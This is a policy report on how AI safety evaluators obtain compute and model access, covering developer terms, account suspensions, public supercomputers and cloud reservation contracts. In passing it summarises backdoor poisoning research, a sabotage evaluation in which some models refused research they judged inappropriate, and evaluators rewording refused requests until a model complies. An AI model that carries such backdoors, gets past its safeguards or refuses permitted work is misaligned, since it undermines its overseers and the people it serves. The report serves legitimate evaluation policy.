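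OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are more explicit. They prohibit customers from using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". The policies do not define "unsolicited", but the natural meaning is testing that OpenAI has not asked for or agreed to. A separate passage on training other models permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". Evaluators therefore apparently need OpenAI's agreement to test whether a model will help build a weapon, but not to test how well it does mathematics.

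These rules don't fit Case A neatly. The agent attacks a network that the evaluator owns, so the ban on breaching other people's systems doesn't obviously apply. But a hacking evaluation is clearly safety testing, and rewording a refused request until the model complies may also count as circumventing a safeguard. The evaluator could drop every task the model refuses, but then the result would not show what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

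OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any use with a national security purpose, which could easily include a state institute's tests of models for hacking ability. It also forbids attempts to extract its models' "protected reasoning" by bypassing safeguards, which an evaluator might want to read to find out whether a model is hiding something.

Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given time, matter as much as the testing bans. A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers prohibits them from bypassing these limits. A copy distributed by Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, contains the same clause. So an evaluator whose account allows 100 million tokens a day can't open nine more accounts to finish case A ten times as fast.

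OpenAI's rules still give evaluators some ways to get access. The company can grant individual partners exceptions, sometimes with written conditions, and customers can appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI says that the wider world should be able to evaluate its models, and it welcomes research publications. It has also paid for or hosted outside tests. But OpenAI decides who gets an exception, and an invitation doesn't guarantee continued service. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers invited to test models before release, allowed it to interrupt or cancel their access and to read their prompts and the models' replies.

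Short access can make a test inconclusive even if the developer never cuts it off. According to OpenAI's published account of its o1-preview model, quoted in a post by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, METR did not have enough time to confidently put an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously.

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A researcher's request for anthrax instructions can be identical to a terrorist's, and the developer usually sees only an account name and a payment card. If the model answers, the instructions may leak. Some output, especially certain images, is illegal to produce no matter who asks for it. These risks justify checking an evaluator's identity and security, including how they will store the results, but they don't justify letting the developer veto who may test its product.

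### Suspended accounts and the safe-harbour proposal

Developers enforce their terms mainly by closing accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so those cases are hard to check. In the one case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made the account difficult to replace, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees.

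The artist, a co-author of the paper, was testing for copyright infringement rather than danger. Longpre and colleagues also concede that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They acknowledge that their evidence on researchers' experiences came from informal conversations, and only with people who had gone ahead with safety research. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out anyone who gave up for fear of losing an account. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects on the same account. Many researchers had turned to Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account that a supplier could close.

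As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" of two voluntary promises by developers. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Without it, a developer might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law on breaking digital locks. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their existing policies. The promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't waive criminal law.

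Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers promise not to suspend safety researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer would hear appeals from researchers who had lost their accounts. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of that protection unclear.

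One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would cover only people who could later show they had followed the rules. That works for a lawsuit, where a court can review what happened. It is less reassuring when a model gives out a weapon recipe, because a later finding of bad faith can't take the recipe back. For the most dangerous tests, the other half of the proposal, approval in advance, is safer.

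Neither promise supplies any compute. An evaluator with full legal protection and an account that nobody can suspend would still have to pay for tokens, and could face a daily token limit far too low for case A. The safe harbour is useful because it removes a reason to cut off evaluators who are already customers, but a guarantee also has to cover quantity and speed.

### Rivals and their evaluators

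Suppliers also have a motive to refuse customers who compete with them. In 2026 Anthropic asked Meta for computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided not to provide chips for the time being, Hindustan Times reports. The article gives no reason, and Meta may simply have wanted the chips for itself. Some suppliers do serve competitors. Anthropic rents a very large amount of capacity from Musk's company, which builds a competing model.

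Access to models provides a clearer example. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said that OpenAI could keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It treated evaluation as a separate and legitimate use even in a dispute with a direct rival, but nothing obliged it to do so.

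Independent evaluators can break these rules by accident. Suppose an auditor is testing another company's model and uses one of OpenAI's models to grade the transcripts. The auditor gives the scores to the company, which uses them to train a safer version. OpenAI forbids customers to supply scores or labels for training a competing model, even if someone else does the training, and applies the rule to output from evaluations. OpenAI says it is concerned that training on its models' output can pass on their abilities without their safeguards. The auditor might avoid the problem by grading with an open-weight model on its own chips, but it would then need more GPU-hours.

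### Withdrawal over a customer's conduct

Cloud providers have cut off customers over how they used the service. The best-known American case is Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 10, 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said it had alerted Parler to 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks, and that Parler could not or would not remove such material quickly enough.

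Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that the contract allowed it to act at once if a customer broke the rules. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case went on. Parler stayed offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. An evaluator that lost its servers for that long would miss an entire 30-day review, even if it later won in court.

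Suppliers can cut off government customers too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It continued to provide other services to the Israeli military.

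Both companies acted on a principle many people would support, that a supplier should be able to stop helping with something it believes is seriously wrong. Developers have asserted the same freedom against governments, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But evaluators' ordinary work can look like serious wrongdoing from outside, because they store instructions for weapons, write malicious code and let agents attack computers. A provider that examines only billing records and network traffic might not be able to tell a hacking test from a real attack.

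The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that providers have reason to worry. A cloud provider that hosts a hacking test has to consider its other customers and its own liability if something escapes the test. It can reasonably insist on an isolated network and a contact who can be reached at any hour. If the evaluator agrees to these conditions beforehand, the provider has much less reason to cut off service during the test.

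### Refusals aimed at the testing itself

The evidence that suppliers obstruct evaluators specifically for evaluating AI systems is strongest for AI developers. OpenAI has a written ban on unsolicited safety testing, and Longpre and colleagues report suspended accounts at four companies. In the cloud cases, the customers were start-ups, a social network and a military unit, and none of them lost service for testing an AI system. These cases show that a cloud provider can withdraw compute quickly and that a court may not stop it, but they don't show that any cloud provider or chip maker has used this power against an evaluator because of its findings.

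The fear still has some basis. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. All three could lose money if an evaluator's report delayed a release, and all three rent out the chips the evaluator might be using. But an evaluator studying an open-weight model could move to another provider, and a company caught punishing a safety tester would look as though it had something to hide. A cloud provider also has little reason to notice a customer renting 64 chips.

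In a shortage, a deliberate refusal would be very difficult to detect. A provider that wanted to keep an evaluator out could say it had no chips until September, which many honest providers were telling everybody in April 2026. It could also insist on a three-year contract or leave an email unanswered. The evaluator could not distinguish these responses from the treatment Krea received. If a government protected evaluators only against deliberate retaliation, they would have to prove a motive that the supplier never has to reveal. It would be more practical to make the protection depend on whether evaluators receive the compute.

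## Computers owned or funded by the state

A government can get round some of these refusals by building a supercomputer and giving evaluators time on it, or by paying for their time on somebody else's machines. Davies and Vipra (2025) studied both kinds of scheme in *Computing Commons*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI's effects on society. Drawing on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, they distinguish four types of public compute: general-purpose scientific supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller data centres, and vouchers for use with commercial cloud providers.

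A voucher pays the evaluator's bill, but the evaluator still has to find a cloud provider with spare chips that is willing to serve it. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. Officials decide who can use a state-owned machine, and no cloud provider can overrule them. Davies and Vipra consider machines built for AI effective for AI research, including safety research. They also found that most public compute mainly serves researchers, so its rules may suit a university group better than an auditing firm.

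### Buying a supercomputer

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives free computing time to researchers, small companies and public bodies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). The university runs the machine for the government.

A public computer the size of Isambard-AI usually takes three to five years from funding to opening, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The government confirmed the money for Isambard-AI in late 2023, and the machine opened to users less than two years later, in August 2025. Even at that speed, a state has to buy the chips long before it knows which models evaluators will test on them.

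Owning chips can be cheaper than renting them if evaluators use them enough. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. At that price, the 64 chips in case B would cost £2.6 million, or about 4% of AISI's annual budget. Renting them for one six-week study cost roughly $175,000 in October 2026, so the purchase price would pay for about 20 studies. Over five years, buying would therefore cost less than renting if evaluators ran more than four such studies a year, which would keep the machine busy a little under half the time. Electricity and staff would raise that threshold, and a small machine might cost more per chip than a large one.

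### Applying for time

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, handles most applications to use the AIRR. The routes differ widely in size:

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Enough for case B (64,512)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in any sector | 10,000 | No |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 | No |
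| AI open access call | UK universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Yes, but closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Selected UK start-ups | Up to 1 million | Yes, for start-ups only |
| AISI's dedicated track | AISI, which can share it | No published figure | Probably |

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* page describes the Gateway route. A member of staff checks each application for novelty, expected benefits and fit with government policy, and places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI allocates whatever computing time is free, starting with the top tier. If there are too many good applications, it holds a partial lottery, with priority for people who have not used the AIRR before. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying.

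A month would take up all of a 30-day model review. The award is also small, since 64 chips would use up 10,000 GPU-hours in six and a half days. UKRI may add another 50% once a project has used most of its time, but the total would still be less than a quarter of case B. An evaluator could try splitting the study into several applications, but each would have to make sense on its own and could still lose the lottery.

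Case B fits the larger route, described in the UK government's *AI open access call*. The call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, enough for 124 studies of that size. Applicants each reviewed up to five other proposals, and anyone who did not submit their reviews was disqualified. UKRI put applicants in separate groups so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. It then allocated the hours using tiers and a partial lottery until the budget ran out. Applications closed on July 17, 2026, and projects could start no earlier than August 24, more than five weeks later.

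The call's six priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not among them. An evaluator could present case B as AI for scientific discovery, because that area covers new algorithms and software tools. But reviewers scored each proposal on its fit with the priorities, and many of those reviewers presumably wanted the same chips for fusion or medicine.

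A usage quota could still slow an evaluator that won an allocation. If UKRI spread 64,512 GPU-hours evenly over a six-month project, the evaluator would have about 15 chips at a time instead of 64, and a six-week study would take six months.

Universities are exempt, but other organisations may also have to put in money. When a small organisation does industrial research, the free compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the government valued the compute for case B at its October rental price of $175,000, the evaluator would have to cover at least $75,000 of other costs. A more basic obstacle for foreign evaluators is that all projects must take place in the UK and benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. METR, which is American, would at least need a British partner.

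### AISI's share of the machine

AISI does not have to enter these competitions because the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives it a dedicated track on the AIRR. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, also has a track, and each body decides how to use its share. The roadmap does not specify the size of AISI's share, but this is the closest thing any evaluator has to a guarantee of time on a public computer.

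AISI can lend its share to others. Geodesic Research, a non-profit that studies how training shapes AI behaviour, thanks AISI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) for access to Isambard-AI and says the work would have been impossible without it. An outside group with AISI's support can therefore skip the public queue. Geodesic also used free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade results, so the project still relied on developers for some of its compute.

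The University of Bristol describes two AISI projects on Isambard-AI. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study "poisoning", in which someone plants harmful text on the internet in the hope that developers will train on it. The team trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in any of them, although researchers had assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) acknowledges the use of Isambard-AI.

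The other project, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. More documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while more documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Researchers could not have run either experiment through ordinary access to a closed model, because they had to control all of the training data. Both experiments show the value of public compute, though neither tested the safety of a model that people already use.

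AISI tests leading commercial models differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, would sabotage safety research. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, and a second model simulated the people and software around it. The team found no sabotage, although the two newer Claude models often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate.

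All four models were closed, as was the model playing the rest of the company, so Isambard-AI could not have run any of them. Souly and colleagues could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, which made it harder to tell whether GPT-5 suspected a test. For one comparison, they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because they had no access to the early version. More chips at Isambard-AI would not have given them GPT-5's full reasoning or the early version of Opus 4.5.

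They also would not supply the 100 billion tokens for case A. Isambard-AI could help with the rest of that study. It could run an open-weight model to grade the transcripts and, if the operator allowed hacking tests, host the simulated company network that the agent attacks.

Case B suits the machine well. Each GH200 contains an H100 GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. That is 16 gigabytes more than an ordinary H100, so a trillion-parameter model would fit on 11 GH200s instead of 13 ordinary H100s. In practice the evaluator would use 12 GH200s, because the machine groups its chips in fours. 64 chips would therefore hold five copies of the model.

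### More requests than chips

If every chip in Isambard-AI ran day and night, the machine would supply

5,448 chips × 365 days × 24 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year.

Start-ups alone have asked for more than that. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government fund received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Meeting those requests would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for 17 months.

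The comparison probably exaggerates the shortage. The start-ups applied within three months but did not necessarily want to use the time that quickly, and people tend to ask for a lot of anything that is free. The fund also rejects most of them. By April 2026 it had awarded just over 3 million GPU-hours to six companies, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). But demand isn't confined to start-ups. The University of Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has attracted more requests than it could meet, and one project to build language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours.

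The fund responded in June by doubling the compute available to its start-ups. But AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament in April that Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips as at its launch, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless some of those chips were idle, giving start-ups more time on Isambard-AI reduced the time available to other users.

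Evaluators need a comparatively small share of Isambard-AI. Case B's 64 chips are 1.2% of the machine. If the government reserved them all year, evaluators could run eight such studies back to back with little effect on other users. Evaluators outside AISI have no such reservation, but a minister could create one without buying any chips.

The state can also clear other users off a machine, which few commercial providers would do for a small customer. The terms of the open access call let officials pause users to make room for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. If a dangerous open-weight model appeared, AISI could in principle take over all of Isambard-AI and complete case B's 64,512 GPU-hours in about 12 hours, provided the work could be split evenly across the whole machine. But a university group halfway through an evaluation might lose its chips to higher-priority work,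 with as much notice as officials can manage.

State-owned computers also carry a political risk, because a government can have a commercial interest in the companies being evaluated. The government that allocates time on the AIRR also invests in AI companies, and the roadmap describes partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere as a way to gain a British "stake" in advanced AI. An evaluator with damaging findings about a company that ministers have backed would have to ask those ministers' officials for its next allocation. Nothing suggests that officials have refused anyone for this reason, but state ownership moves the power to refuse from a company to a government.

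### America, Europe and California

The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has about as much computing power as Isambard-AI but serves a far larger country. It began as a pilot, with contributions from the federal government and 26 companies and non-profits. Some of the compute comes from government supercomputers, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate the rest as cloud credits and other resources. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) put its total power in August 2025 at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or about 5,000 H100s. They thought this was probably too little for the country's researchers, let alone anyone else.

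The AIRR and the NAIRR have nearly the same number of chips, but official figures make the AIRR look more than five times as powerful. The UK government credits it with 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 quintillion calculations a second. The UK and NAIRR figures probably count calculations at different levels of precision, since a chip can do far more of them per second with shorter numbers. The UK's promise to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 is also measured in these exaFLOPS, from 21 to 420, so faster chips would deliver part of the increase even if the number of chips stayed the same. An evaluator should ask for GPU-hours on a named type of chip.

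American researchers can also apply to the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, which shares out time on university supercomputers, and to the Department of Energy's INCITE scheme. One safety paper, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), used GH200 chips, the type in Isambard-AI, through two ACCESS allocations. Nagar and Eaves mention no share reserved for evaluators in any of these programmes, so American evaluators compete with all other applicants.

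European countries share their largest supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. These include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and, since September 2025, JUPITER in Germany, which has roughly 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Nagar and Eaves also describe a plan for nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity, and for 15 "AI factories" by 2026, which are centres that combine supercomputers with help for researchers and companies.

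EuroHPC time is free, and universities, public bodies and companies can all apply, including British ones, as the UK is a member. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used both Leonardo and Isambard-AI, which suggests that evaluators could use more than one computer in case one refuses them or has a long queue. However, companies must agree to publish their results. A firm auditing a developer in confidence could hardly accept that condition, and nobody should publish working attack code.

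CalCompute, California's planned public cluster, has no computers yet, so evaluators cannot use it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill on AI safety, and its sponsors then put CalCompute into a second bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law sets up a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but it does not pay for any chips.

Canada plans to spend about C$890 million over seven financial years on a public AI supercomputer, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. China is linking its data centres into a national network from which researchers can buy computing power much as they buy electricity. India gives out vouchers for computing power.

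### Cloud credits and Nvidia's gift

The UK has also begun to pay for time on private machines. Its *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved cloud providers. At October's H100 price, £400,000 would buy nearly 200,000 GPU-hours, three times what case B needs. Credits are available sooner than a new supercomputer, but they have the same weakness as vouchers, and only a contract that reserves capacity would fix it.

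In October 2026 Nvidia, the chip maker at the top of the supply chain, announced a gift of compute worth $250 million over five years for British research into the safety and security of AI agents. Some of it will go to Imperial College London and two new research laboratories, one led by the University of Oxford and the other by University College London. Most is for the wider community of AI safety and security researchers in the UK. The announcement does not name AISI as a recipient.

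Nvidia will not hand over any chips. It will pay for time on the machines of British cloud companies in its partner network, and it has yet to agree on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. The value in GPU-hours depends on the price that Nvidia and these companies settle on:

| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year for $50 million | Chips running all year | Case B studies a year |
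|---|---|---|---|
| $2.72 (H100, October 2026 estimate) | 18.4 million | 2,100 | 285 |
| $4.08 (Blackwell, April 2026) | 12.3 million | 1,400 | 190 |
| $8.00 (a high list price, for comparison) | 6.3 million | 710 | 97 |

At the lowest price, the gift would add computing time equal to more than a third of Isambard-AI's yearly output, all of it for safety and security. Even at the highest price, it would be a very large amount by evaluators' standards. The second row understates the computing power, because a Blackwell chip does more work in an hour than an H100. But the gift's dollar value is fixed, so if H100 rental prices rose by another 60%, as they did in the year to October, $50 million would buy 11.5 million GPU-hours instead of 18.4 million.

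Nvidia announced the donation in a press release, with the usual warning that actual results, including the donation's value and timing, could differ materially from what it describes. Under English law, a promise to give something for nothing is generally unenforceable unless the donor makes it in a deed, a formal signed and witnessed document. If Nvidia ended the programme after two years, researchers would be $150 million short and would have no hardware to fall back on, because the programme only gave them time on someone else's machines.

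Nvidia has no obvious reason to withhold the gift, and doing so would bring terrible publicity. But its profits depend on selling chips to the developers whose models these researchers will study. It also intends some of the research to use its own security software and designs, and the announcement does not say who will choose the projects. The terms are still open, so the government could make the gift much more dependable by asking for a signed deed with a yearly minimum in GPU-hours and an independent panel to pick the projects.

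The gift would suit case B very well but, like Isambard-AI, could not supply the tokens for case A.

### Ageing machines and the companies that replace them

Public computers wear out and become outdated. The roadmap warned in July 2025 that most of the UK's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The AIRR's second machine was originally Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which came into full service that month with 1,024 Intel chips. By October 2026 UKRI had replaced it on the Gateway route with Zenith, a new Cambridge machine with AMD chips. The government spent £36 million on the upgrade. *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, 2026) reported that it would make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

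In May 2026, an MP asked when the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn were bought. The science department replied that it did not keep the dates centrally, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its delivery partners had bought the machines as whole systems and ordered the parts in stages.

Evaluators could still use an ageing machine for case B, although the work would take more GPU-hours than on newer chips, and each copy of a larger model would occupy more GPUs. The GPU in a GH200 is an H100, a design that Nvidia announced in 2022, yet H100 rents rose by 35% between January and October 2026, which suggests that customers still find the chips useful.

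The AIRR's next big machine will cost £750 million. According to *Expression of Interest* (2026), an invitation to potential hosts from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the 2029–30 financial year. Much of the money will go on chips designed for inference, or running trained models. Most evaluation work is inference, so the machine should suit evaluators. DSIT will control the access policy whoever hosts the machine, and could reserve a share for evaluators in that policy before the chips are delivered.

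The government still has to buy those chips from someone. AMD, Intel and Nvidia have all supplied the AIRR, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists them as partners. Buying from several makers protects the UK if one refuses an order or a foreign government blocks a sale. It also creates more work for users, because software written for Nvidia's chips often relies on Nvidia's programming tools and may need changes to run on AMD's. Davies and Vipra advise governments to shield their plans for public compute from industry lobbying, which is probably difficult when the chip makers are partners.

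If Nvidia stopped selling to the UK, Isambard-AI would keep running because its chips are already in Bristol, though the university might eventually struggle to get spare parts. The 2028 machine would be more exposed because the department would have to find another company willing to supply its chips. The department has earmarked £350 million of its budget for chips from an established maker and the data centre to house them.

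## Government contracts that reserve capacity for evaluators

A government that can't wait for its next supercomputer can book chips in a private data centre and decide which evaluators use them. The type of contract determines how firm the booking is. Credits pay for chips, but the evaluator still has to find them. A framework agreement settles prices and conditions in advance, so public bodies can order without a new tender each time, but it often leaves the supplier free to say it has no capacity. US agencies also use indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the agency must buy a stated minimum and the supplier must fill further orders up to a stated maximum. A reservation sets machines aside for particular dates, and the buyer pays for them even if nobody uses them.

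Reserving the 64 H100s in case B for a whole year, at October's estimated price of $2.72 an hour, would cost about $1.5 million. That is less than 2% of AISI's annual budget but 15% of CAISI's. If evaluators ran eight six-week studies on the chips, each study would cost about $190,000, slightly more than renting the chips for that study alone. If they ran only two, each would cost $760,000. A reservation therefore makes most sense if the government can share it among several evaluators, though the provider's terms may not allow sharing.

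### What Amazon's standard terms allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells server reservations called Capacity Blocks. A customer can book one to 64 servers up to eight weeks ahead, for up to six months. In June, AWS (2026) extended Capacity Blocks to GovCloud, its data centres for US government bodies and regulated industries. Each AWS H100 server has eight GPUs, so case B would need eight servers for six weeks, well within the limits.

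The customer pays the full price upfront, which protects a booked study from later price rises. According to InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026), the January increase applied in every region where AWS sells the blocks. A 15% rise would add about $26,000 to a $175,000 study that had not yet been booked.

A government that wanted to buy an AWS Capacity Block for a university or a non-profit would run into AWS's resale rules. The May 2026 version of AWS's Service Terms makes Capacity Blocks nontransferable, bans their resale and forbids customers from requesting them through a third party. In July AWS also banned the resale of its On-Demand Capacity Reservations, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. If AWS suspects resale, it can cancel the purchase or shut down the servers.

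However, AWS lets a buyer share a block with other accounts in the same "organization", a group of accounts under common management, so an evaluator's account could join the government's group. New accounts and those with little billing history don't qualify, which would exclude a newly founded evaluator. AWS makes shared capacity available first come, first served, so the government would need to set its own timetable to prevent one evaluator from using all 64 chips while another waited. The government would also have some control over the evaluator's account, which an evaluator studying the government's own use of AI might reasonably dislike.

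The standard terms give AWS several ways to withdraw machines that a customer has reserved:

| What AWS may do | Notice | What happens to the customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account that it reasonably believes is a security risk, could create liability or is in material breach | Takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Fees continue, with no credits for lost service |
| End the agreement for any reason | 30 days | Capacity Blocks are nonrefundable |
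| End the agreement to comply with the law or a government's request | Takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Capacity Blocks are nonrefundable |
| Remove content that breaks its rules | Two business days, or none if the content is illegal or may disrupt the service | No compensation stated |
| Shut down or replace a server because of failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements" | None stated | Possibly a credit for the lost time |

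Case B lasts 42 days, so if AWS gave 30 days' notice on the first day, the evaluator would lose its chips with 12 days of work left. AWS promises a partial refund on some longer reservations if it ends the agreement without cause, but the clause on Capacity Blocks contains no such promise. An arbitrator might refuse to let AWS keep the money for machines it had withdrawn, but the evaluator's study would still be unfinished.

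The power to suspend is a greater worry for hacking tests. Under the June 2026 version of AWS's Customer Agreement, AWS can suspend a customer whose activity "could" harm other customers' systems or expose anyone to liability. A test in which an agent attacks a simulated network could easily meet that standard if AWS didn't know that the network was isolated. ConductAtlas found that the August version still had the suspension clause. AWS can change the agreement at any time by posting a new version.

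The agreement also incorporates an acceptable use policy, and AWS can ask for materials to check that a customer is complying with it. An evaluator that had promised a developer confidentiality might be unable to share those materials. Another clause lets customers evaluate AWS's own services only if they give AWS everything it needs to repeat the test and include the same information in anything they publish. On its face, this would require someone testing an Amazon model through AWS to reveal secret test questions, which developers could then use in training.

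Reserving machines doesn't secure use of a closed model. A government might try to buy the tokens for case A from AWS, which also resells other companies' models, but either AWS or the model's supplier could then stop the test. AWS can end its agreement with a customer immediately if a partner that supplies the technology ends its relationship with AWS or requires a change to the service.

These are standard terms, and the documents allow for separately negotiated agreements. A government buying at significant scale should ask for one. The standard terms require the US government to stop using the service if they don't meet its needs.

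### What a court would award

An evaluator that loses its reserved chips may recover very little under AWS's standard agreement. AWS limits its liability for an unavailable service to service credits. It caps its other liability, with a few exceptions, at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. If case B was the customer's only purchase, the cap would be about $175,000, even if a dangerous model went untested as a result. Disputes with AWS's American company go to arbitration instead of court, although an arbitrator can order the same remedies as a judge. The agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so if the government had signed the contract, a university using the chips would have to rely on the government to bring the claim.

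Without such a cap, courts usually try to put the buyer in the financial position it would have been in had the supplier kept its promise. Suppose a government had reserved the chips for case B at $1.70 an hour and had to replace them at $2.72. Its basic claim would be

64,512 GPU-hours × $1.02 ≈ $65,800.

That would help only if another provider had chips to rent.

A court can order the supplier to perform the contract if money would be an inadequate remedy. This order is called specific performance. The best English precedent for evaluators is *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*, which arose from the oil crisis of 1973. A supplier tried to end a long-term contract when its customer had almost no chance of finding petrol elsewhere, and the judge barred the supplier from withholding petrol before the trial. In the American case *Laclede Gas v Amoco Oil* (1975), an appeals court ordered Amoco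 to keep supplying propane under a long-term contract. Laclede could still buy propane at the time, but the court doubted it could find another long-term supply.

Judges are more reluctant to order a company to carry on a complicated business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because courts would have had to keep supervising it. A cloud provider could make the same argument, and add that H100s are interchangeable, so the evaluator could rent them elsewhere at a higher price. This second argument is weaker for the tokens in case A, which only one developer can supply.

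If its supplier suspends service, an evaluator with a 30-day review needs an interim order within days. A judge is unlikely to grant one if the contract appears to allow the suspension. Parler asked for such an order against Amazon in 2021 and lost. A contract that limits the supplier's right to suspend service is therefore safer than relying on a judge to read the standard clause generously.

### Clauses that would protect the reservation

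A better contract would remove the right to terminate without cause while a reservation is running. The provider would approve the safety arrangements for each hacking test in advance. If something went wrong, the provider could disconnect the test from the internet instead of suspending service, but it would have to keep the machines and data intact while both sides investigated. For case A, the contract with the developer would name the exact model version and set a total of 100 billion tokens, with at least 3.3 billion available each day.

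Financial penalties can discourage a supplier from giving the chips to a higher bidder. Andreessen Horowitz's start-up lost its place to a buyer offering triple the price. If a buyer offered triple the price in case B, the supplier could collect about $526,000 for chips it had promised for $175,000. A penalty of less than $351,000 would still leave the supplier better off breaking the contract.

Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty that is too large. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have considered whether the sum is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in performance, and a government could argue that its interest in a timely safety test is substantial. American courts generally consider whether the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. They might find $351,000 excessive if the evaluator could have replaced the chips for a third of that.

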